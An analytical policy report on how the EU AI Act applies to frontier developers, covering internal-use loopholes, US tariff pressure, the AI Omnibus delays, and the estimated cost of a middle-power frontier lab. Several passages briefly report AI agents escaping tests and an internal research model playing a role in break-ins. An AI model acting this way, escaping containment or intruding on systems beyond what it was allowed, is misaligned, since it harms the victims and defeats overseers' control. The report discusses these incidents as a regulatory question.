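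Removing a model from the market would cost its developer far more. If a third of Anthropic's revenue still comes from outside the United States, and the EU accounts for a third of that (a share invented for illustration), leaving the EU would cost the company about $1.3 billion in sales every three months. But European companies that depend on the model would lose access to it, so the Commission has good reason to hesitate.

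Checking developers' answers is harder than demanding them. Before the powers took effect, Virkkunen said that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe, a Brussels news service. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil-society groups and several researchers and members of the European Parliament point out that the most demanding duties rely on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about training compute and test results. Without that ability, a developer that underreports a problem faces little risk unless an outsider or a whistleblower notices. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which could help more than extra paperwork.

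### Does the Act cover models that stay inside the company?

A developer can use its strongest model in-house for months before releasing it, or never release it. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before making it public. It is unclear whether the Act applies to an unreleased model, and the dispute depends on the difference between models and systems. A model is the trained network. A system, such as a coding agent with access to a company's servers, also includes the software and permissions that let the model do things.

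The Act applies to a general-purpose model when a company places it on the EU market. It applies to an AI system when a company either places it on the market or puts it into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". The simplest argument that the Act doesn't cover a model kept in-house is that the model is not on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

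The best argument that the Act covers models used in-house starts from the fact that engineers rarely use a model except through a system. Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. On this reading, a developer whose engineers in Dublin use an in-house coding agent would owe the duties for the model inside it. Pistillo finds this more persuasive than reading "placing on the market" to include internal use, which would remove most of the difference between that term and "putting into service". He adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover weaker in-house systems but leave out those that contain the most capable models.

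But Recital 97 also supports the other side. The text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts a provider's own model when it is used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Under the next sentence, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". That could mean that frontier models never qualify for the exemption, or only that they must meet whichever obligations apply to them, which leaves open whether they can be exempt. Courts can use recitals to interpret a law's articles but not to override them, so Recital 97 is unlikely to settle the question alone.

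One of the AI Act's two exemptions for research covers models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads it narrowly, arguing that a model that a company trains for sale and also uses in its research has more than one purpose. He compares the Act with the EU's chemicals law, which separates scientific research from research aimed at products. However, scientific research has a broad meaning under the GDPR, which includes privately funded work and technological development. A developer that trained a model only to do AI research would have a better claim to the exemption than one that used its commercial model for the same work. That is worrying because a model built to design its successors is among those that regulators would most want to examine.

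The other exemption covers research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. The summer's incidents have made it the centre of the dispute, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that an agent's escape from a test does not put it into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, also quotes an unnamed Commission official, who agrees that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing but says it can if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

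Scannell seems to have the better argument on the wording, since the Act's test is whether someone placed a model on the market or put a system into service, and an escape is neither in any ordinary sense. The Commission has the better argument on the Act's purpose, because a law about large-scale harm would work badly if it didn't cover harm from the strongest models. The facts may also help the Commission. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in one of the incidents. If staff were also using that model for everyday work, the Commission could argue that OpenAI had already put it into service. No court has ruled on these questions.

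Even the narrow reading gives the Commission some influence over what happens before release. Once a model is covered, its provider must assess and reduce risks over the model's whole life, including its development. The Commission can therefore ask how a company tested a model Europeans now use, and what the model did in-house before release. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, goes further and describes a power to evaluate models before release. That power would be valuable, but whether the Commission has it depends on which reading is correct, and that is still unsettled.

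Whether the Act covers internal use matters because a developer that keeps a model in-house has no European customers for it to lose. If the Act does cover internal use, the Commission can still put pressure on the developer through its other products, since the fine depends on the whole company's turnover. If it doesn't, the developer can avoid the rules by not selling the model. A company gives up less by keeping its best model to itself as it gains more from using AI to build better AI.

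Even under a broad reading of the Act, a company could avoid "own use in the Union" by letting only its staff outside the EU use the system. But the Act also covers systems whose output is used in the EU, and the Commission could argue that a new model is the output of the AI that helped design it. That would be an ambitious claim, because it could apply to almost any product designed abroad with AI.

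California can regulate internal use more directly because many of the leading developers are based there. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. They must also send summaries of those assessments to the state. Even a large market does not give a middle power this authority over the companies.

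### Did EU rules change what developers do?

Most frontier developers now publish a safety framework, which says what dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. The dates suggest that the Code of Practice did not start this. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, and xAI published a draft. All of this happened before the Code existed and before SB 53 became law.

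The dates do not completely rule out European influence, because the Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021 and companies may have adopted voluntary measures to prepare for regulation or to shape it. But Anthropic's framework came before EU negotiators had agreed on any rules for models with systemic risk. The companies also influenced the Code, which drew on their existing frameworks. By April 2025, for example, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had thresholds for AI that can automate AI research, and the Code then listed the same ability as a source of systemic risk.

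A better test is to look at what the EU requires and California does not. Every signatory of the Code's safety chapter must assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, which SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk omits. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the Code came out. The timing is consistent with an EU effect, although the company attributed the change to its own research. OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from the risks that its main framework tracks in April 2025, while the Code was still in draft, and signed the Code anyway. A developer can assess manipulation in reports to the AI Office without changing its public framework.

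xAI is another possible case. It replaced its draft framework with a finished version in August 2025, about three weeks after it agreed to sign the safety chapter. But it had promised that version for the spring and was already late, so the Code may have affected only the timing.

The effect of California's SB 53 is easier to see because the law requires publication. In December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework and cited SB 53 as the reason. The independent scholar Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, cites Anthropic as a company that voluntarily adopts EU standards. This example is hard to use as evidence because Anthropic had a framework almost two years before the Code and wrote a new one for California.

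| Practice | Before August 2025 | EU rules | California's SB 53 | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Common among leading developers | Framework goes to the AI Office; a public summary where needed | Requires publication | Voluntary commitments |
| Testing for AI that automates AI research | In the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Listed as a source of systemic risk | Covers risks from internal use | Voluntary commitments |
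| Assessing harmful manipulation | Uneven | Required by the Code | Not covered | Possibly the EU, for Google DeepMind |
| Summarising training data in public | Rare | Required | Not covered, but another Californian law requires it | EU and California, with poor compliance |
| Reporting serious incidents to a government | No general duty | Required | Required | Both laws |

The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, but Euractiv reports that many have given only sketchy information or none. Some of the companies that received the Commission's copyright requests had not published a summary. Few developers published summaries before the Act required them, so this should be the EU's clearest success. A Californian law that took effect in January 2026 also requires developers to describe their training data, which will make it hard to tell which government's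 rules caused any future improvements.

Incident reports are a more convincing change. According to Euractiv, OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act of one of the summer's break-ins. Before the Act, a company might still have told a European regulator about such an incident, but it could have waited or told only the victim. The notification gave the Commission a reason to ask questions while the evidence was fresh.

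The rules may also prevent companies from weakening their safety practices. A company can abandon a voluntary promise when a competitor gets ahead. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for instance, says the company may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A binding rule discourages this. The effect could be larger than anything in the table, but it is hard to measure because the evidence would be a company continuing to run a test despite pressure to stop. California's law has the same effect, so the EU's contribution would be clearest if California repealed its law and developers kept up the practices that both laws require.

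### Have other governments copied the Act?

Two laws can look alike because one government copied the other, or because both worry about the same problems. Shared wording, categories and thresholds are better evidence of copying than a shared wish for safe AI. Greenleaf gives Chile as an example of copying. In 2024, the Chilean government proposed a bill that sorts AI into levels of risk, from unacceptable to none, much as the EU does.

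Brazil's bill is also close to the European model. The Senate approved it in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. Like the AI Act, it bans some uses of AI as excessively risky and puts stricter duties on a list of high-risk uses. The senators added a set of rights for people affected by AI, such as the right to contest a decision, and a requirement that developers pay for copyrighted works they use in training. The maximum fine, 2% of revenue in Brazil up to 50 million reais (roughly $9 million), matches the one in Brazil's privacy law, which was itself based largely on the GDPR. Europe therefore influenced the bill partly through Brazil's own privacy law.

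South Korea borrowed less from the EU. Its AI Basic Act, passed by the National Assembly in December 2024 and in effect since January 2026, has a category of "high-impact" AI that resembles the EU's high-risk uses. Like the EU, it requires large foreign providers to appoint a local representative. But it bans no uses, and it also promotes the country's AI industry. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is negligible for a frontier developer.

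South Korea's rule for the largest models applies above 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. President Biden used the 10²⁶ threshold in his 2023 executive order on AI, and California uses it in SB 53. The part of South Korea's law that matters most to frontier developers therefore uses the American threshold.

American states have borrowed from the AI Act in different ways. Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI resembles the Act in that it distinguishes developers from the companies that use their systems and requires assessments of each system's effects. Its main aim is to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, a long-standing concern of American civil-rights law. Texas legislators began with a similar bill and removed most of its duties for private companies before passing it in 2025.

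California's SB 53 has more in common with the Code of Practice, since both require a safety framework and incident reports. But both also resemble what developers had promised in Seoul, and those promises explain the similarity at least as well as copying does. California's legislature had also passed a frontier AI bill in 2024, before the Code existed, though the governor vetoed it. New York openly followed California. Its governor negotiated changes to the RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, to bring it closer to SB 53.

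When the duties match, it matters little to a frontier developer whether California copied the EU or both drew on a common source. A company that has written a framework and set up incident reporting for California can reuse much of that work for the EU. This lowers the cost of complying with the EU's rules and makes developers less likely to leave the European market over them. California can also affect how much of the European model spreads. If other governments can satisfy their voters by copying California's shorter law, they have less reason to adopt requirements found only in the EU's rules, such as the assessment of harmful manipulation.

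## Can the United States and AI companies make Europe back down?

A developer that dislikes a European rule can keep a product out of Europe and hope that users complain to their governments. The US government can put tariffs on European exports that have nothing to do with AI. Europe has faced both kinds of pressure, mostly over its privacy, competition and online-content laws. Neither has yet weakened the AI Act's rules on frontier models, but those rules have had little time to provoke a dispute.

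### Products that companies kept out of Europe

The table lists eight well-known cases from 2023 to 2025. The list is incomplete because companies often launch features late in Europe without explanation. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is the EU's competition law for the largest technology platforms.

| Product | Held back | Law at issue | Did it arrive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy (OpenAI) | March 2023, after an order from Italy's privacy regulator | Privacy | Yes, after about four weeks |
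| Bard chatbot (Google) | Spring 2023 | Privacy | Yes, July 2023 |
| Meta AI assistant | June 2024 | Privacy (training on Europeans' posts) | Yes, March 2025, with fewer functions |
| Llama models that process images (Meta) | July 2024 | Privacy, though Meta blamed "unpredictable" regulation in general | The licence for Llama 4 (April 2025) still excluded EU companies |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones and iPads | June 2024 | DMA | Yes, spring 2025 |
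| ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode (OpenAI) | September 2024 | OpenAI named no specific law | Yes, October 2024 |
| Sora video generator (OpenAI) | December 2024 | OpenAI named no specific law | Yes, February 2025 |
| Live Translation on AirPods (Apple) | September 2025 | DMA | Yes, December 2025 |

Four cases concerned privacy law and two concerned the DMA. No company named the AI Act as its reason, although Meta's complaint was broad enough to include it. The Act's ban on AI that infers people's emotions at work or school, which some users suspected covered Advanced Voice Mode, took effect in February 2025, after the feature had reached Europe. OpenAI also left Britain and Switzerland out of the first launch of both its products. Those countries have privacy laws similar to the EU's but no AI Act, so a privacy review is the more likely explanation.

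These eight cases provide little evidence of how developers will react to the AI Act, because they all began before the Commission could enforce the rules on general-purpose models.

In most of these cases, the company adapted more than the regulator did. OpenAI gave Italians more information about its use of their data and a way to object to it. Apple changed Live Translation to comply with the DMA and then released it. Apple's explanation for the earlier delay is also plausible, since the company offered Apple Intelligence in Europe on Macs, which the DMA did not cover. Apple may have hoped to embarrass the Commission as well, but the law did not change.

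Of the delays that have ended, the longest lasted about nine months. Such a delay would matter more for a frontier model than for a translation feature, because Chinese developers are only months behind the leaders. European customers might switch to a Chinese model instead of waiting. They would be worse off if that model were inferior, but the American developer would also lose sales, which limits how long it can hold out.

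Some companies respond to EU rules by making a permanent, separate version of their product for Europe. *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* (2025), from the Centre for European Reform, a London think tank, reports that Microsoft sold a version of Windows without its media player only in Europe, and that Meta offered paid subscriptions as an alternative to targeted advertising on Facebook and Instagram only there. More recently, Google's head of global affairs, Kent Walker, complained that the DMA forces the company to remove live hotel and flight prices from European search results, according to Superville and Binkley's *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices* (2026). Separate versions stop a rule from spreading abroad, but the rule stays in force in Europe.

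The best-known threat over the AI Act itself came from OpenAI. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, which was still a draft. He withdrew the threat within days.

### American tariffs

A government can impose costs that a company cannot. Suppose Washington adds a 5% tariff on €20 billion of annual machinery imports from Europe. If the exporters absorb the whole tariff, they lose €1 billion a year, more than the €890 million the Commission fined Google under the DMA in July 2026. The machinery makers have no part in Google's case, but they can press their own governments to have it dropped.

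In February 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs on countries that taxed or regulated American technology companies in ways he considered unfair. That July the EU and the United States agreed on a 15% tariff on most European exports. In return the EU promised to remove its tariffs on American industrial goods. It also said it would not make online services pay network operators for the traffic they generate, and that it intended to buy $40 billion of American AI chips. It did not agree to change the DMA, the AI Act or the Digital Services Act (DSA), its law on illegal content and other risks on online platforms.

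The threats continued after the deal. Days after the two sides published the details in August, Trump warned countries with digital taxes and rules that they would face more tariffs and limits on exports of American chips, according to DW's *Digital taxes put US-EU trade talks under pressure*. In November his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, came to Brussels and offered lower steel and aluminium tariffs if the EU rolled back its technology rules, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick Says EU Must Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025). Those tariffs stood at 50%. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, replied the same day that the rules were "not up for negotiation", according to Bloomberg's *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025).

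In December 2025 the US Trade Representative threatened to impose fees or restrictions on European services. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* reports that the office named companies including the software company SAP and the French AI developer Mistral. A country that builds its own AI company therefore gives Washington another target. A week later the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States. One was Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, and the others worked for groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. Breton had also helped negotiate the AI Act, but the American complaint was about online speech and the Digital Services Act (DSA).

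Washington's main legal tool is now Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US impose tariffs on countries whose trade practices it finds unreasonable or discriminatory. The Supreme Court struck down Trump's biggest tariffs, which rested on other powers. *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that members of Congress wanted a Section 301 investigation into the DMA and DSA. Trump announced an investigation on 24 July, the day after the Google fine, and said the penalties would be "entirely reversed".

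### What the pressure achieved

The EU kept its side of the tariff deal. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved it by 440 votes to 151, according to Stan's *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now* (2026), which noted that the future of the DMA and DSA under American pressure remained open. The EU has also agreed to discuss its digital rules. ITIF, a Washington think tank, quotes the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, in *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) as saying in April that the two sides were discussing the DMA "really for the first time ever". Euronews (2026) reported that the same month the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, offered a digital dialogue but no changes to legislation.

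After the Google fine, ITIF complained that the EU's general approach to American companies had not changed. ITIF wants Washington to retaliate, so it has a reason to say that milder pressure failed. But the Commission did fine Google, and it had already fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million under the DSA in December 2025.

The EU could also give way by enforcing its laws less strictly, which is harder to detect than a change in the law. In September 2025 the Commission held back a €2.95 billion fine on Google's advertising business after Šefčovič objected, though it issued the fine a few days later. Thomas reported in *EU To Dilute Digital Act Despite Tough Words-Officials* that officials that November expected the Commission to keep trying to calm American concerns despite Ribera's tougher line. The size of the July 2026 fine is also consistent with weaker enforcement. Superville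 and Binkley put it at about $1 billion and the annual revenue of Google's parent company at $403 billion, so the fine was about 0.25% of revenue, while the DMA allows up to 10%. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, however, so a small fine doesn't prove that the Commission feared tariffs.

In October 2026, the United States was still asking for softer DMA enforcement. Penfrat (2026) quotes a Politico report that Washington would not lower tariffs on steel products and a range of other goods without it. By 1 December, the United States had removed about three-quarters of the steel and aluminium tariffs it had promised to cut, according to *USA hotar EU-handeln igen* (Elvis Nilsson, 2026). Ireland's trade minister called this proof that dialogue works. Neither side has said that the Commission offered weaker enforcement in return.

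US tariff threats over digital rules are less persuasive because conceding on those rules would not protect Europe from other tariffs. In November 2026, the US Trade Representative's office found that 14 economies had unreasonable excess capacity in manufacturing (USTR, 2026). According to Elvis Nilsson, its proposals would raise the tariff on affected European industries from 15% to 20%, in conflict with the 2025 deal. European steel and chemicals makers could still have faced this increase even if the EU had repealed the DMA that summer.

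American pressure can also make compromise less popular. Scott (2026) argues in *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust* that Trump's failed attempt to annex Greenland in early 2026 hardened European politicians more than any dispute over technology.

Little of this pressure concerned frontier models. The main exception came in April 2025, when the US mission to the EU objected to the draft Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Commission published the Code three months later, and most leading American developers signed it. A fine on OpenAI or Anthropic would test Europe harder, because it would give Washington a specific penalty to retaliate against, as the Google fine did.

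### How the EU could retaliate

The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law in force since December 2023, applies when a foreign government uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state change a policy. An offer to cut steel tariffs only if Europe weakens the DMA seems to fit that definition.

The procedure starts with a Commission investigation, which should normally take no more than four months. National governments then have about eight weeks to decide whether coercion has taken place. They vote by weighted majority, so no single member state can veto the finding. If talks with the foreign government fail, the EU can impose tariffs, restrict services and investment, exclude companies from public contracts or limit intellectual property protection. The first two steps alone can take about six months, while Trump can announce a tariff in a social media post.

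Europe's power to restrict services matters most for AI, because the United States sells Europe far more digital services than it buys. But restricting American cloud or AI services would also hurt the European companies that rely on them. The threat to restrict these services would be more credible if those companies had good alternatives, so Europe's dependence on foreign AI makes its AI rules harder to defend.

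Member states have been reluctant to use the instrument. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, called for its use in January 2026, when Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries over Greenland. Trump withdrew the threat within days, before the EU had started the procedure. In November, EU trade ministers supported the Netherlands against an American bill that would restrict sales by ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines. When the Dutch minister asked how the EU should respond if Washington went ahead, his colleagues said it was too early to discuss, according to Elvis Nilsson.

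As a simpler option, the European Parliament can vote to revoke the EU's own tariff cuts. The Commission must report to Parliament on the tariff deal by the end of 2026. Revoking the cuts would punish a broken promise on trade, but it would also endanger the steel relief that exporters have already received.

### The AI Omnibus

The AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, is the clearest case of Europe retreating on AI rules. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI in areas such as hiring, education and policing from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cooley. It also postponed the duties for AI that acts as a safety component in products such as toys and medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

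Some products will remain exempt after the delay ends. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), high-risk systems in the first group that are already on the market in December 2027 will have to comply only if their makers substantially modify them. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore sell it for years without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

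The Omnibus did not delay the duties for general-purpose models or the start of the AI Office's enforcement powers. It also added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers both systems designed for this purpose and those that foreseeably produce such images because they lack reasonable safeguards. The Omnibus also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems, such as ChatGPT, whose provider also makes the underlying model.

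The timing makes it plausible that the Omnibus was a concession to Washington. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, five days before Lutnick's visit, and Eunews (2025) described the wider package, which also covered data protection, as already favourable to American multinationals. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, went through the plan with Lutnick and Greer when they met, according to Mexico Business News' *US-EU Trade Talks Link Steel Tariffs to EU Tech Rules*. American companies that sell hiring software benefit from the delay. But the Omnibus left the rules on frontier models in place and strengthened the office that supervises the American companies that make them. It also did not change the DMA, Washington's main complaint.

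European worries about competitiveness explain more of the Omnibus text. In 2024 a report by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, warned that regulation was holding back European technology companies. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* places the Omnibus within the Commission's competitiveness agenda. One provision simplifies paperwork for companies with fewer than 750 employees and at most €150 million in turnover, which excludes OpenAI and Google. Competitiveness doesn't explain everything either, because the companies also asked for a pause in the rules on general-purpose models and did not get one.

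Unfinished technical standards best explain which duties the EU delayed. The European standards bodies had not finished the specifications for high-risk AI, so companies would have had to comply without knowing which tests would satisfy a regulator. Cooley calls this the primary reason for the longer of the two delays. Developers of general-purpose models already had the Code of Practice, so the same argument did not apply to them. Many national governments were also late, and only a few had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point.

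Late standards most likely made a delay hard to avoid, but they do not explain the help for medium-sized companies or the weaker duty to train staff in using AI. Legislators probably added that relief because they were concerned about competitiveness. American pressure may have made them more willing to reopen the law, but the main changes can all be explained without it. Parliament and the national governments also rejected some of the Commission's proposed cuts. For example, companies that decide their own system is exempt from the high-risk rules must still register it.

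### Is Europe a greater danger to its own influence?

In a January 2025 paper for the Centre for European Reform, Zach Meyers argues that Europe's influence over technology rules depends more on how much it imports than on the size of its economy. The EU buys about 30% of the world's services imports, and Europe provides 22% of Meta's revenue and 24% of Apple's. Meyers adds that a manufacturer facing strict rules can ship its goods elsewhere, but an online service that leaves Europe just loses its European revenue, because it can already reach most of the world at almost no extra cost per user.

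This last argument is weaker for frontier AI while compute is scarce. Meyers's case also depended on there being no rival American standard, and California's SB 53 now partly provides one. He foresaw that a second Trump administration might retaliate, but he thought careless lawmaking in Europe was the larger danger.

The EU has passed more than a hundred digital laws in recent years, often quickly, and Meyers thinks legislators spent too little time on how the laws interact. National governments then add requirements, which can force a company to offer different versions of a product within Europe. Legislators now also treat global influence as a goal, although it began as a side effect of good laws. Like Siegmann and Anderljung, Meyers expects companies to confine a rule to Europe if it makes their product worse. He adds that a rule users like can spread because companies may be embarrassed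 when people abroad ask why Europeans get better treatment.

Meyers praised the AI Act for letting industry help write the technical standards, but admitted that this process is slow. That slowness then became the main reason for postponing the high-risk rules, because legislators had set deadlines that the standards bodies could not meet. This mistake has done more visible damage to the AI Act than American tariffs or withheld products have, which supports his view that the EU should worry first about the quality of its own laws.

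## What would it cost to build a frontier AI developer outside the United States and China?

Anton Leicht's *The Moonshot* (2026) puts the cost of building a frontier AI developer outside the United States and China at about $500 billion over four years. One argument for building one under friendlier control is that Europe's rules are harder to defend while its companies depend on American AI. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, published the estimate in June 2026, days after a US export-control order led Anthropic to suspend its leading model, Fable 5, for all users. He doubts that governments will pay, and he expects some readers to treat the essay as a plan and others as proof that no such plan could work.

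### The estimate line by line

The items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion:

| Item | Cost over four years ($ billion) | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 | About 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, which need 5–6 gigawatts of power |
| Political compensation | 80 | Payments to households, industry and regions that host data centres |
| Staff | 65 | Just over 3,000 people |
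| Existing firms | 25 | Roughly half of the coalition's AI sector |
| Interim compute | 25 | Rented chips and public supercomputers, until the new data centres open |
| Grid and power generation | 10 | New lines and power plants |
| Electricity | 3 | Running the data centres |
| Foreign coding agents | 3 | AI systems that write and run code, for the first 18 months |
| **Total** | **486–511** | |

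More than half of the money goes on chips and data centres. Leicht assumes that the project needs about as much compute as one major American lab has already scheduled. With few customers at first, it would need less compute to run models for users, but perhaps more for research. His figure works out at $92,000 to $100,000 per chip, including a share of the data centre. A newcomer would pay more than the largest American companies because it would have to hire construction expertise and outbid other buyers for scarce chips. Even counting each Blackwell chip as one older H100, which understates its capacity, 3 million Blackwells would be 38 times the capacity that Abecassis and colleagues charted for the G7 without the United States in October 2025.

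The staff budget has four parts: $2.5 billion for about seven founders, $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, $40 billion for 3,000 other employees and $10 billion to replace the shares that recruits give up when they leave American labs. The total is $62.5 billion, which Leicht rounds up to $65 billion. The $10 billion for senior researchers looks too high, because at the $5–8 million a year he suggests, 150 people would cost $3–4.8 billion over four years.

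The $3 billion electricity budget looks too low because it would cover only about one year at full power. Data centres drawing 5.5 gigawatts use about 48 terawatt-hours a year, which would cost $2.9 billion at an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour. But tripling the budget would add only $6 billion to the total, so neither of these problems changes the overall conclusion.

Leicht admits that almost all of his figures are guesses. He says he is not an expert on chips and data centres and that his numbers "might be off by a lot", though he is fairly confident of the order of magnitude. He calls the staff figures speculation. His $25 billion for interim compute can be compared with a market price. Anthropic pays SpaceX, which now owns xAI, $15 billion a year for compute, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*. At that rate, $25 billion would pay for 20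 months.

The next table varies the two largest items, assuming that the cost of chips and data centres rises in proportion to the number of chips. The other six items stay at a combined $131 billion.

| Total cost ($ billion) | Political compensation of 40 | Political compensation of 80 | Political compensation of 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million chips | 309–321 | 349–361 | 429–441 |
| 3 million chips | 446–471 | **486–511** | 566–591 |
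| 4.5 million chips | 584–621 | 624–661 | 704–741 |

Halving the number of chips would save about $140–150 billion, while halving the political compensation would save $40 billion. The compensation, which Leicht calls "effectively a package of bribes", would include cheaper electricity for industry and payments to people the project harms. Governments have considered some of these payments anyway, so the extra cost of the project may be lower than the total.

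Leicht's chip estimate of $275–300 billion may already be out of date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, up from $441 billion and $518 billion in earlier press reports. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's contracts also cover serving its customers and may run longer than four years.

In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with a podcast on AI, Leicht said that a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion to the cost, because chips would be harder to get, the American labs would be further ahead, and the US government would be more alert to the project. At that rate, a project started in December 2026 would cost about $600 billion.

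### How that compares with American spending

The American companies Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more in the first nine months of 2026 than Leicht's four-year total for the middle-power project. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined capital spending in that period at over $515 billion, including more than $210 billion in the third quarter. They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the full year, including $220 billion by Amazon. The middle-power project would average $125 billion a year.

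Leicht considers this comparison misleading, because the big technology companies need enough compute to serve billions of people. A single AI lab is a closer match. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. Its revenue now covers most of its costs, and it rents much of its compute from companies that paid for the data centres themselves. A new public developer, by contrast, would start without customers, so governments would have to pay for the data centres up front.

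xAI shows what a late entrant with a rich owner spends. Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1* puts the company's 2025 capital spending on AI data centres and chips at $12.7 billion. In the first quarter of 2026 alone, xAI had capital spending of $7.7 billion and an operating loss of $2.5 billion, according to Constellation Research's *SpaceX's IPO*. Four years at that pace would cost about $163 billion, or somewhat less because the operating loss already includes depreciation on some of the same equipment. That is about a third of Leicht's total. But xAI has struggled to keep up with the leaders and now rents compute to one of them, so its spending is better evidence of what it costs to get close.

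Middle powers could afford the larger sum, $125 billion a year. Even if the EU paid for everything, that would be about 0.7% of its GDP, based on Brookings' figures that EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, equal to 13.6% of GDP. Getting governments to agree would be harder. Changes to the EU's long-term budget need the support of every member state, and Leicht told 80,000 Hours that probably no treasury in the world would happily pay its share today.

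### What the money does not secure

The project would need Washington's permission to buy its chips, because the US government can stop Nvidia from exporting them. Europe could not build replacements within five years, as Leicht points out in the 80,000 Hours interview. It therefore can't rely on the argument some American officials make for selling chips to China, which is that a ban would push Chinese companies to develop their own. Leicht thinks Nvidia is the best hope, because it wants many buyers and has influence in Washington. According to Brookings, the United States could also tighten cloud contract terms or use its security relationships to discourage countries from joining. Smaller projects face the same problem. Noetra, a Japanese venture that builds AI for robots and factories and is funded by 44 companies and organisations, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

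Permission would not guarantee prompt delivery. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late, according to Fitzgerald. Construction is also slow. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated 42 months for a German data centre, which would leave only six months of a four-year project. Leicht hopes a project could deploy a frontier model within about two years of its launch, so his plan depends on rented compute and on countries that build faster. He points out that Germany built terminals for liquefied natural gas within ten months during the 2022 energy crisis.

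A new developer would also need researchers who know the methods that frontier labs use now. The labs keep many of these secret, but employees take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. Leicht describes hiring them as "basically somewhat legal industrial espionage". He expects it to become less effective, because labs increasingly keep their teams apart and use AI agents for work that once required people to share information. The labs' secrecy also weakens the argument by Abecassis and colleagues that middle powers could "call home" many of the most-cited researchers. Citations measure published work, and a famous professor may know less about training a current model than a young engineer who recently left OpenAI.

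High pay would not be enough to attract these people. In Leicht's view, they join a project if they trust its leaders' judgement and believe that governments will not interfere. He would buy companies such as Mistral and Canada's Cohere for their teams but would not build the project around them, because he thinks top researchers believe these companies have failed to reach the frontier.

Frontier AI developers now also depend on coding agents, which already do much of the work in a frontier lab. A developer without good agents falls further behind as its competitors' agents improve. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it secretly limited the model's help with frontier AI development tasks, such as building the software that trains a model across many chips, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). The company expected the limits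 to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers protested, it apologised and promised to make the limits visible, but did not remove them (The Next Web, 2026).

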